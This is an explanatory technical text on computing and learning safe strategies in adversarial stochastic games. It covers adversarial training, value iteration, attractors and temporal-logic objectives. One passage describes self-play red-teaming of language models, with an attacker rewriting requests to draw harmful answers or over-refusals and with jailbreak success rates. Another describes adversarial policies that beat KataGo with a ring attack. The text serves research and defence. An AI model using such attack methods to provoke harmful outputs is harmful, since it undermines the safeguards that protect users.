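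In the corridor game, training can also cycle if the two sides take turns, each training until its strategy and estimates stop changing. If the adversary starts by waiting, the agent learns to go short. The adversary then learns to block, and the agent switches to long. The adversary now never gets to move, so all its strategies are equally good replies, including waiting. If its next round of training leaves it waiting, the agent goes back to short. The final agent's exploitability is 0 or 0.3, depending on when training stops, and when it is 0.3, the last training scores show no crashes.

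An adversary can also be too strong for training to work. In simulated walking, it may keep knocking the robot over before the robot learns to walk. Wu, Zhang and their co-workers penalised the adversary when the robot was already close to falling, and their robot earned higher returns with less variation between runs. But this adversary is no longer trained to find the worst disturbance, so its failure to find one that makes the robot fall is weaker evidence that none exists.

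The same gap between an equilibrium and the result of training appears in work on language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to provoke either a harmful answer or a refusal of a harmless request, and the defender replies. A second model judges the outcome.

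They prove that in an idealised version of this game, where an unsafe reply earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe at equilibrium. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would earn −1. The defender could do better by refusing everything, which would earn at least 0, so this would not be an equilibrium. As in any zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees it the value of the game, which here is at least 0.

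In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge. The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. For a defender that samples, the same argument bounds only the average reward on each prompt. A model that answers a prompt perfectly half the time (reward 1) and harmfully the other half (reward −1) averages 0, which is consistent with equilibrium if the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt.

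Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one. Their results suggest that training made the models safer but left them well short of equilibrium. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, fell from about 22 to 11 per cent after training. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell from 76 to 66 per cent.

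### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Board games are a cleaner test because the rules determine who wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned largely by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in "visits", and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

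Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. When planning ahead, the attacker ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time.

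Human amateurs easily beat this attacker, so ordinary match results would have ranked it far below KataGo. If the players take each colour equally often, the game is symmetric and its value is a winning probability of 0.5. A strategy that wins only 3 per cent of its games against some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The defended program reliably beat the original attacker, but after further training the attacker could beat it again. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence on later versions and tried two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate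 distant parts of the board directly.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

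Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack. The differences between them are slight to a human, and the defence is much the same each time. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, which won it 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks on KataGo take too much computing to be practical.

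An attacker that wins less than half of its games, say 42 per cent, does not prove that the program it plays is exploitable, because an optimal player would win at least half. Such a result is still a warning, since these attackers rely on the program making blunders that a competent human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues count a program as "human robust" only if nobody can make it commit such blunders, and none of the defended programs met this standard.

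KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so these figures describe older versions. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The match is a more recent measure of KataGo's ordinary strength but provides little evidence of its exploitability, because Shin won by playing solid Go and avoiding fights, whereas an attacker looks for positions that the program misjudges.

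### What testing can establish

Testing can put a statistical bound on how often a strategy fails against the opponents in the test. If a strategy fails with probability f in each game, it gets through n independent games without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. With n = 1,000, that probability drops below 5 per cent once f exceeds about 0.3 per cent. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 games can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The bound is roughly 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million games without a failure.

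Clopper-Pearson intervals, which Tseng and colleagues report with their win rates, extend this calculation to tests with some failures. The intervals are wide when the test is small. After KataGo's first round of defensive training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 7 of 40 games (17.5 per cent) against it at 100,000 visits, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 33 per cent for the attacker's true win rate.

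Testing against several opponents weakens the bound for each. Suppose a strategy plays 1,000 games against each of 16 opponents and never fails. To be 95 per cent confident in all 16 bounds at once, the developer can allow each bound a 1-in-320 chance of being wrong, which raises the bound on each failure rate to about 0.58 per cent. These bounds don't apply to an untested opponent, however many games the strategy plays against the other 16. If the developer instead draws opponents at random from some population, the bound covers only the average failure rate over that population.

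The test games must also be independent and come from the same distribution as later games, so the bound fails if an opponent waits in the corridor during the tests and blocks afterwards.

The same arithmetic is far more useful to an attacker, who needs only one opponent that beats the strategy. The 1,000 straight wins against KataGo playing without search put the attacker's win rate above 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is enough to establish a weakness, but showing that a strategy has none requires a proof that covers every opponent.

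### How much disturbance breaks a strategy

Exploitability is defined for an agent that always carries out the moves it chooses. In practice, wind may push a drone sideways or a motor may fail to respond. Treating such events as random noise can hide a strategy's weak points, while letting an adversary cause them without limit may rule out every useful strategy. Grover and colleagues instead count how many disturbances it takes to break a strategy, where each disturbance replaces the agent's chosen action with another.

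A strategy must meet a requirement such as "reach G with probability above 0.7". Its breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances the opponent needs to make it violate that requirement. The expected version uses the average number of disturbances per run. The worst-case version uses the largest number in any run, ignoring a set of runs whose total probability is zero.

Suppose the agent in the corridor game always goes long, but a disturbance at s can push it into the corridor, where the opponent blocks. After one disturbance, the agent reaches G with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 if it is not disturbed again. If the opponent can cause a second disturbance whenever the agent returns to s, the probability falls to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. More disturbances bring it closer to 0.6. Each disturbance that actually occurs lowers the probability by 0.15, so the expected breaking point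 is the required drop divided by 0.15.

| Required probability of reaching G | Expected breaking point | Worst-case breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Above 0.7 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Above 0.6 | 2 | No finite number |
| Above 0.5 | Unbreakable | Unbreakable |

The two measures differ most when the requirement is "above 0.6". The opponent has to disturb the agent on every visit to s. This takes only two disturbances on average, because most runs end quickly, but no fixed limit is enough for all runs. Always-short violates the first three requirements with no disturbances, since blocking alone limits it to 0.6.

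Some strategies break only if the disturbances continue forever, and for these Grover and colleagues measure how frequent the disturbances must be. For a given memoryless strategy, they compute the expected breaking point in polynomial time, using the same reduction to a one-player problem that finds the worst opponent. Computing the worst-case breaking point takes a series of linear programs, each allowing one more disturbance than the last. Finding the most resilient strategy is harder, because both players have choices again, and in the worst-case version the agent may need to remember how many disturbances have happened.

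## Computing safe strategies when the game is known

An agent that knows all of a game's rules and probabilities can calculate a safe strategy instead of learning one. The calculation accounts for every possible opponent, including those that no tester has thought of. The corridor game is small enough to solve by hand, but larger games need algorithms. The simplest algorithm works for games without chance.

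### Attractors and winning regions

Suppose the players take turns, every move leads to a single known state, and the agent has to avoid a set of bad states. The attractor is the set of states from which the opponent can force the play into a bad one. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, compute it by starting with the bad states and enlarging the set by two rules:

- Add an opponent's state if at least one of its moves leads into the set.
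- Add an agent's state if all of its moves lead into the set.

A state where the opponent moves is added to the unsafe set if at least one action can lead into the set. A state where the agent moves is added only if every action can, because the agent would otherwise choose a safe one. The computation ends when neither rule adds a state.

We can try this on the corridor game by letting the opponent choose every outcome that was random before. This adds three opponent states. At L, after "long", the opponent picks G or X. At B, after "block", it picks G, X or s. At W, after "wait", it picks G or s.

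| Round | Added to the attractor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | It is the bad state |
| 1 | L and B | The opponent can pick X |
| 2 | a | The opponent can block, which leads to B |
| 3 | s | "Long" leads to L and "short" leads to a |
| 4 | W | The opponent can send the agent back to s |

The round number is how many moves the opponent needs if both sides play optimally. From s, the agent can hold out for three moves by going short.

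The states outside the attractor form the agent's winning region. By the two rules, the agent always has a move that stays in this region and the opponent has no move that leaves it, so the agent can stay safe forever, as in the earlier argument about sure safety. A shield enforces this by blocking the agent's moves that leave the region.

In the table, only G remains outside the attractor. If the agent can also "stay" at s, one of its moves there never leads into the attractor, so rounds 3 and 4 add no states and the winning region is s, W and G. This agrees with the earlier finding that an agent with "stay" can be surely safe from s but not from a.

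The computation is fast, with a running time proportional to the number of states and moves. A program can work backwards from the bad states and keep a count, for each of the agent's states, of the moves that still lead outside, so it has to look at each move only once.

The result depends on what the opponent is allowed to do. Hsain and Almuhammadi let the analyst delete opponent moves that break a stated rule, such as a limit on an attacker's resources, and prove that this never shrinks the winning region. If a rule forbids blocking, only X and L remain in the attractor of the corridor game, and always-short becomes surely safe. The analyst has to delete the forbidden moves rather than count them as bad outcomes, because otherwise the opponent could win by breaking the rules.

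The existence of a safe strategy also does not determine how well the agent performs while staying safe. Hsain and Almuhammadi analysed five versions of a computer network under attack and found a safe defence for each. They then trained attackers and defenders by reinforcement learning, restricting the defenders to safe moves. In two layouts whose attractors had nearly the same structure, the defenders kept an average of 22.7 per cent of the machines clean in one and 80.7 per cent in the other.

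### Value iteration from below and above

Treating chance as an adversary is too pessimistic for a threshold guarantee, because it equates the long route with a certain crash even though the route succeeds nine times in ten. Value iteration uses the probabilities. It repeats the substitution from the proof of Shapley's theorem, applied here to the corridor game's equations, v(s) = max(0.9, v(a)) and v(a) = min(0.3 + 0.5v(s), 0.6 + 0.4v(s)).

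We can run the method twice, starting once from 0 and once from 1 at both s and a.

| Updates | s from below | s from above | a from below | a from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The true values lie between the guesses of the two runs. Raising a guess never lowers the result of an update, and an update leaves the true values unchanged, so guesses that start too low never rise above them. Likewise, guesses that start too high never fall below them. After k updates, the lower guess is the highest probability of reaching G within k moves that the agent can guarantee. The upper guess is the same quantity when plays still unfinished after k moves also count as successes.

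Many programs run only the lower sequence and stop when an update changes little. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues point out in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (2022) that the widely used tool PRISM-games stopped this way and could return arbitrarily inaccurate results.

For example, suppose the agent has another action at s, "creep", which reaches G with probability 0.0001 and otherwise leaves the agent at s. Creeping never causes a crash, so an agent that keeps creeping reaches G with probability 1. But the lower guesses at s are 0, 0.9, 0.90001, 0.90002. A program that stops when no guess changes by more than 0.0001 stops after the third update and reports 0.90002. Its error is about 0.1, a thousand times the tolerance. A program that computes both sequences would continue, because the upper guess is still 1 at that point. Closing the gap to 0.0001 takes about 69,000 updates.

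### End components

Running both sequences is not always enough, because they can settle at different values. If the agent has "stay" again instead of "creep", the new guess for s is the largest of 0.9, the old guess for a, and the old guess for s. The guess for s still settles at 0.9 when it starts from below, but it remains 1 when it starts from above, because the maximum includes the old guess. Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves the equation for s. The value of the game is the smallest solution, since an agent that stays at s forever never reaches G.

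The cause is an end component, which is a set of states where the play can remain forever if both players choose suitable moves. Here it consists of s and the action "stay". Eisentraut and colleagues correct the upper guess by lowering it to the most the agent can get by leaving. The agent can leave s by going long, worth 0.9, or short, worth at most 0.8 after the first update. The upper guess at s therefore drops to 0.9, and the next update lowers the upper guess at a to 0.75.

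Sometimes the correction has to be repeated because the value of an exit depends on the guess being corrected. In an example from Eisentraut and colleagues, the agent at a state q can gamble, and it then wins, loses or remains at q with probability 1/3 each. It can also move to a state p, from which the opponent can only send it back. Without the correction, the upper guess at q stays at 1, because the agent can move between p and q forever. The correction replaces an upper guess of x with the value of the best exit, which is 1/3 + x/3. Repeating it lowers the upper guess from 1 to 2/3, 5/9, 14/27 and so on, while the lower guess rises from 0 to 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and so on. Both approach the true value of 1/2, and each update reduces the gap between them to a third of its previous size.

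With only one player, a program can merge each end component into a single state before it starts, because the player can move freely within it and all its states have the same value. This fails with an opponent, because the states can then have different values. In a game with two rooms joined by a hallway, for example, the agent can leave the west room with a 0.5 chance of success and the east room with a 0.9 chance, or it can step into the hallway, where the opponent decides which room comes next. The rooms and hallway form one end component, but the opponent will always choose the west room, so the value is 0.5 in the west room and the hallway and 0.9 in the east room.

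Lowering all three upper guesses to the best exit, 0.9, would be correct, but the west room would then be stuck at 0.9. The program has to detect that the west room and the hallway form a smaller end component, and that the opponent will not let the agent leave it for the east room. Eisentraut and colleagues use the lower guesses to predict which moves the opponent prefers, then look for end components that use only those moves. The predictions improve as the lower guesses improve, and the upper guesses converge to the true values.

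Eisentraut and colleagues' algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds at the starting state differ by at most the required precision. A user can also interrupt it at any time and read off the current error bound. The two bounds are also useful when the agent has to estimate the probabilities from data. In their experiments, computing the upper bounds often added negligible overhead. For games where the overhead was not negligible, they developed a variant that uses simulated plays to decide which states to update and can often leave much of the game unexplored.

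An older method bounds the error by adding a tiny chance of failure to every move, so that no play can go on forever. This makes the solution unique but slows convergence. Eisentraut and colleagues note that even a game with 27 states can require a failure probability smaller than standard machine precision.

Strategy iteration computes an exact answer. It fixes a strategy for the agent, computes the worst-case opponent, switches the agent to actions that are better under the resulting values, and repeats until no switch helps. In the corridor game, suppose the agent starts with always-short. The worst-case opponent always blocks, which gives a value of 0.6 at both s and a. Going long is worth 0.9, so the agent switches. The new values are 0.9 and 0.75, and no further switch helps. The method always finishes because there are finitely many positional strategies and each switch improves the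 result. Comparisons cited by Eisentraut and colleagues found that strategy iteration and value iteration perform about equally well overall, with each ahead on some games.

### When both players move at once

Players in a concurrent game may need to randomise. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) explains that a player who has to avoid bad states always has an optimal memoryless strategy, which uses fixed probabilities for the actions in each state. A player who has to reach a target may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that come as close to the value as desired.

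The earlier snowball fight in which the agent hides behind a hill is the standard hard case, often called the hide-or-run game. If v is the value while the opponent still has the snowball, each round is a one-shot game with these payoffs:

| | Opponent holds | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 | 0 |
| Agent hides | v | 1 |

This is Renault's "play again" game without the discount, so the one-shot game again has value 1/(2 − v). The agent's best strategy is to run with probability p = (1 − v)/(2 − v), which gives the same expected payoff against both of the opponent's actions. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and, after k updates, k/(k + 1). This converges to 1, which is the value of the game.

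The formula for p fails when v = 1. It gives p = 0, so the agent always hides, and an opponent who never throws keeps it behind the hill forever. The table assigns hiding the next round's value v, but an agent that always hides never achieves that value. This is the same mistake as counting "stay" as a success. The agent must run with a small positive probability p, which guarantees 1 − p as before. Against an opponent who never throws, a guarantee of 0.99 takes 100 rounds on average, and 0.999 takes 1,000.

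The naive stopping rule also ends the computation too early here. The kth update changes the guess by 1/(k(k + 1)), which first drops below the tolerance of one in a million at k = 1,000. The guess is then still about 0.001 too low, which is again about a thousand times the tolerance.

Another difficulty is that optimal probabilities can be irrational even when every number in the rules is a simple fraction. Suppose the game changes so that when the agent hides and the opponent holds, the agent freezes with probability 1/2 and loses. The equation becomes v = 1/(2 − v/2), which gives v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The agent now has an optimal strategy, which is to run with probability √2 − 1 in each round. The opponent has a safety objective, to keep the agent from home, and should throw with the same probability. As Chatterjee and colleagues note, an algorithm whose strategies use only fractions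 may therefore approach an optimal strategy but never reach it.

Value iteration gives lower bounds on a player's probability of reaching a target, with no known limit on how slowly these bounds converge. Chatterjee and colleagues give an algorithm that provides upper bounds. It produces successively better strategies for the safety player, and linear programming finds the opponent's best response to each one, as it does when we compute exploitability. For example, if one of the strategies keeps the play safe with probability at least 0.4, the other player reaches the target with probability at most 0.6.

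### How hard the problem is

Each update of value iteration takes little computation, but the number of updates can be enormous. In the corridor with "creep", a success probability of one in 10,000 led to about 69,000 updates. If the probability were 10^−30, writing down the game would take only 26 more digits, but reaching the same precision would take about 7 × 10^30 updates. Value iteration is therefore not a polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, including all the digits.

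In 1992, Anne Condon studied whether the agent in a turn-based game can reach a target with at least a given probability. The problem is in both NP and coNP, so a computer can quickly check evidence for either answer. The evidence is a positional strategy, for the agent if the answer is yes and for the opponent if it is no, and the computer checks it by computing the other player's best response. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm seemed possible, but nobody found one for more than three decades.

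*A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) reports the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for turn-based games with a target. The algorithm came from work on a more general problem. The values of a game are the fixed point of an update, meaning the guesses that the update leaves unchanged. As in the proof of Shapley's theorem, the update never increases the largest difference between two sets of guesses. Researchers therefore looked for fast ways to find the fixed point of any update with this property.

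In October, the running time fell to quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists such algorithms for several types of stochastic game, found by an unreleased OpenAI model. Soleymani and Farina (2026) found another in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm keeps a box that is certain to contain the values of all the states, with one dimension per state. In each round, it cuts an eighth off one end of every dimension. The hard part is deciding which end is safe to cut. To do this, the algorithm solves problems with half as many dimensions, whose answers are reliable only very close to the ends, and combines many of these answers by majority vote.

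Soleymani and Farina also pointed out that a polynomial algorithm for these fixed points would settle Condon's problem. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, prove that a method adapted from an OpenAI preprint of 24 November finds approximate fixed points in polynomial time. The method proposes values for all states at once, then uses only the direction in which an update would move each value. The exact values of a turn-based game are fractions of limited length, so a close enough approximation can be rounded to the exact answer, and turn-based stochastic games can now be solved in polynomial time. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, includes a polynomial algorithm for optimal strategies in turn-based zero-sum games among the results from that week in November.

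This does not yet make large games easy to solve. Lu and colleagues' bound on the number of proposals grows as the 60th power of the number of states, times a logarithmic factor. For ten states, the 60th power alone is 10^60. The method may need far fewer proposals in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Lu and colleagues' main result concerns games in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward, which include the problem of reaching a target. For any fixed number of chance states, they find exact values and optimal strategies in a number of arithmetic operations that does not depend on the size of the rewards or probabilities. The exponent in their bound doubles with each additional chance state, so the result is useful mainly when there are few of them.

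Fast algorithms for computing fixed points can also approximate the values of Shapley's discounted concurrent games in polynomial time, as Soleymani and Farina explain. The value of the undiscounted hide-or-run game is harder to approximate this way, because even a discount factor of 0.9999, applied to each round in which the agent hides and the opponent holds, gives a value of 0.99 instead of 1. For undiscounted concurrent games, Chatterjee and colleagues decide whether the value is at least p by translating the question into a formula about real numbers. Their method needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time, and they consider it mainly of theoretical interest.

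### Solvers and the size of games

Few software tools are available for solving stochastic games. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed those available in September 2026. PRISM-games handles safety and reachability in stochastic games. Mungojerrie handles parity objectives, which can require some events to recur forever, but it uses reinforcement learning and guarantees an optimal result only in the limit. Storm, a leading program for problems with a single decision-maker, can read stochastic games but not solve them. An older tool, GIST, no longer seems to be available.

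Memory is the main limit on game size for a solver that stores each state separately. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's network game, each machine has one of five conditions, such as clean, compromised or isolated. Ten machines have about 9.8 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can store. Twenty machines have about 95 trillion, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take some 760 terabytes, before counting the extra states needed to track whose turn it is and any history needed to check the safety requirement. The simulation-guided method of Eisentraut and colleagues can handle larger games when only a small part of the game affects the answer, because it doesn't have to build the rest.

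## Learning to satisfy temporal-logic requirements

An agent that doesn't know a game's transition probabilities has to learn by playing. It learns to maximise rewards, so someone has to turn the safety requirement into rewards. This is easy in the corridor game, where the agent gets 1 for reaching G. It is harder for a requirement such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter the danger zone", which concerns a whole infinite play. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) describe designing such rewards by hand as laborious and error-prone. They instead write the requirement as a logical formula and derive the rewards from it automatically.

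### Formulas, automata and products

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite plays. It combines facts about the current state, such as "the robot is charging", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. "Next p" means that p holds one step later. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that. "Eventually p" and "always p" have their ordinary meanings.

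In the corridor game, the safety objective is "always not X" and the reach-avoid objective is "(not X) until G". The order of nested operators matters. "Always eventually charging" requires a robot to keep returning to its charger, however long it stays away each time, while "eventually always charging" requires it to reach the charger at some point and stay there forever.

To judge a play, a learner needs to remember only part of its history. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, stores this information. At each step, it reads which facts hold and updates its state. Suppose the agent in the corridor game has to drop off a parcel at a and then reach G, written "eventually (a and eventually G)". The automaton only has to track whether the play has passed through a.

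The product of a game and an automaton is a larger game whose states are pairs, such as "at s, parcel not delivered" and "at s, parcel delivered". In the parcel task, the agent must go short first, because reaching G with the parcel counts as failure. From a onwards it plays the ordinary corridor game, so the value is still 0.75. The agent's best strategy, to go short before the delivery and long afterwards, is memoryless in the product. In the original game this strategy needs one bit of memory, and the best memoryless strategy, always-short, guarantees only 0.6.

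### Parity conditions

No finite part of a play can settle whether a robot will keep returning to its charger, so the automaton for this requirement can't have a state that means "done". A parity automaton instead gives each step a number, called a colour. A play meets the requirement if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. Two requirements about charging need only one automaton state each, with these colours:

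| Requirement | Colour when charging | Colour when not charging |
|---|---|---|
| Always eventually charging | 1 | 0 |
| Eventually always charging | 1 | 2 |

If a robot alternates forever between charging and not charging, the largest recurring colour is 1 under the first requirement and 2 under the second, so the robot meets only the first.

Every LTL formula has a deterministic parity automaton, whose next state depends only on its current state and the facts it reads. In the product of the game and this automaton, both players have optimal positional strategies, although either may need memory in the original game. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the opponent needs memory. A robot must eventually either charge forever, or work forever while returning to the charger infinitely often. It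 can work while charging. Whenever it is at the charger and switched on, the opponent can switch it off or move it to a workspace without a charger.

If the opponent always switches the robot off, the robot turns itself on again and never leaves the charger. If the opponent always moves it, the robot works all the time and keeps coming back to charge. The robot meets the requirement in both cases. An opponent who alternates between the two actions can prevent this, because the robot then stops working infinitely many times and leaves the charger infinitely many times.

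### From colours to rewards

Bozkurt and colleagues derive both rewards and discount factors from the colours. If there are κ colours, numbered from 0 to κ − 1, and ε is a small positive number, a step with colour c has

reward = ε^(κ−c) if c is odd, and 0 if c is even

discount factor = 1 − ε^(κ−c)

Suppose κ = 3, ε = 0.01 and the play has settled into a loop. If the loop alternates between colours 1 and 0, the agent collects 0.0001 at every visit to colour 1, and its discounted total is about 0.99. If the loop alternates between colours 1 and 2, the agent collects the same small rewards, but each visit to colour 2 reduces all later rewards by 1 per cent, so the total is only about 0.01. As ε shrinks, the totals tend to 1 and 0, and the steps before the loop matter less and less. For any two positional strategies in the product, the expected total therefore tends to the probability that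 the play meets the requirement.

The parcel task needs two colours: 1 at G after a delivery and 0 everywhere else. Against a worst-case opponent, the agent's best expected total from the start is about 0.731 with ε = 0.1 and 0.7498 with ε = 0.01. The true value is 0.75.

The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities. It translates the formula into an automaton before training. At each step, it observes the new state, updates the automaton, looks up the colour and applies the minimax-Q update with the matching reward and discount. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each product state and keeps running the automaton as its memory.

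Bozkurt and colleagues' main theorem is that for every finite turn-based game and every LTL formula, there is some ε′ > 0 such that minimax-Q converges, for any ε up to ε′, to a strategy with the highest worst-case probability of meeting the requirement. They prove it for a faster version of the construction, described below, but the argument also works for the basic one. Because there are finitely many positional strategies, any two different probabilities they achieve differ by at least some fixed amount. When ε is small enough, the totals are close enough to the probabilities to rank the strategies correctly.

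The theorem assumes that the learner sees the full state and that the learning rates shrink in the usual way. It also requires both players to try all their actions repeatedly during training, which rules out training only against an opponent who always waits.

### Rare rewards and many colours

Hahn and colleagues had earlier modified the game so that a step with colour c ends it with probability ε^(κ−c). If the game ends there, the agent wins if c is odd and loses if c is even. A win earns an undiscounted reward of 1. They prove that for small enough ε, an optimal strategy in this game is also optimal for the original requirement.

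With the same colours and the same ε, the two constructions give every pair of strategies the same expected total, because a chance of ending the game works like a discount, as in Shapley's original model. But the learner gets a tiny reward at every odd-coloured step in Bozkurt and colleagues' version, and a reward of 1 very rarely in Hahn and colleagues' version. With five colours and ε = 0.01, a step with colour 1 gives a reward of 10^−8 in the first version and has a 1-in-100-million chance of ending in a win in the second.

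Bozkurt and colleagues speed up learning by adding colours only as needed. The learner starts with a single colour and treats any larger colour as the largest one in use. Each time it meets a larger colour, it switches with a small probability to a level that includes that colour, and it never switches back. A colour that occurs only a few times will probably not cause a switch, but one that recurs forever eventually will.

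Another approximation uses only three colours. The agent commits to one odd colour, counts larger colours as bad and gets no reward for smaller ones. This gives only a lower bound on the probability of success, because the opponent can respond to the agent's choice.

The experiments compared the methods by training a robot on small grids. The robot had to either stay in a workspace while repeatedly charging and visiting an assigned cell, or stay at a charger for good. Either way, it had to avoid a danger zone. The automaton for this requirement had four states and five colours. The opponent could make each move go sideways with probability 0.2.

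| Method | Grid 1: stay at a charger outside the workspace | Grid 2: stay at a charger in the workspace | Grid 3: move between two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colours from the start | Learned | Took about 10^8 steps | Still improving slowly |
| Colours added when needed | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Three colours | Learned | Learned fastest | Failed |
| Hahn and colleagues' random endings | Poor | Failed after 10^9 steps | Failed |

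On the second grid, the largest recurring colour of a successful play is 1, which explains the slow learning with all five colours. On the third grid, the opponent can pull an agent that commits to colour 3 into a cell where only colour 1 counts. If the agent commits to colour 1, the opponent can pull it out again.

On a larger grid, where the best guaranteed probability was 0.9, adding colours when needed gave a near-optimal strategy from the hardest starting cell. Using all the colours reached only about 0.5, and the other two methods learned nothing useful.

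For all of these grids, Bozkurt and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to compute the worst-case opponent for each learned strategy, so the scores are exact. They also trained neural networks for continuous versions of the small grids and for a simulated robot arm. The theorem does not cover these cases, and their scores come from 1,000 test runs against a hand-designed opponent. A run on the continuous grids counted as a success if the largest colour in its second half was odd and made up at least a fifth of the steps. The results suggest that the method can work in larger systems, but they don't bound the worst case.

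### Mungojerrie and the value of a check

Hahn, Perez and colleagues present *Mungojerrie*, a software tool that translates temporal requirements into rewards, trains agents and includes its own model checker. According to its documentation, it is mainly for testing reward schemes. After training, a user can freeze the agent's strategy and compute the guaranteed probability that it meets the requirements.

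Hahn and colleagues had tested their random endings this way on 14 games, including tic-tac-toe and a pursuit game between a cop and a robber. They tuned the settings separately for each game. In 13 games, the learned strategies guaranteed a probability within 0.01 of the best possible. In the remaining game, two robots move around a grid with about 46,000 states, and the agent can meet its requirement with probability 1. The learner's estimate was also 1, but according to the model checker, its strategies guaranteed only 0.94 on average.

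The model checker needs the transition probabilities. In an unknown game, a developer would have had only the learner's estimate, which was too high. Baier and colleagues aim to develop certificates for parity games, which could let others confirm what a strategy guarantees when a model exists.

### Why an automaton shouldn't guess against an opponent

With a single player, researchers often use simpler automata that have only two colours but sometimes require a guess about what will happen next. These automata can fail when there is an opponent.

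Suppose the opponent picks left or right in every round, and the requirement is "always eventually left, or eventually always right". Every play meets it. A guessing automaton might start in a mode that accepts the play only if left keeps recurring. The agent can switch it at any time, permanently, to a second mode that accepts the play only if every later pick is right.

If a coin decides each pick, the agent never switches modes and wins with probability 1. If the agent makes the picks itself, it switches only if it plans to pick right forever. If an opponent makes the picks, it can pick right until the agent switches and then pick left. If the agent never switches, the opponent can pick right forever, so left doesn't recur as the first mode requires. The agent therefore loses in the product even though it can't fail in the original game.

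A deterministic automaton avoids the problem because it has no choices to resolve. Some nondeterministic automata also work against opponents, namely those whose choices can always be resolved correctly from the past alone. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) used deterministic Rabin automata in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*. These automata have one or more pairs of state sets, and a play succeeds if, for some pair, it keeps visiting the first set and eventually stops visiting the second. Their rewards were exact for a single pair but gave only a lower bound for several. Their later work with parity automata removed this limitation.

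Hahn and colleagues describe a related failure in a shortcut for one-player problems. The shortcut adds a small device that commits at random to one of the colours it has seen and then waits for that colour to recur. It cut training time on a task with six colours from 58 seconds to 14, but it can fail when there is an opponent. For example, an opponent may be able to produce colour 3 forever or switch, after a single 2, to producing colour 1 forever. The agent wins in both cases because 3 and 1 are odd. But if the opponent produces 3s until the device commits to 3, and then switches to 1s, the device never registers a win.

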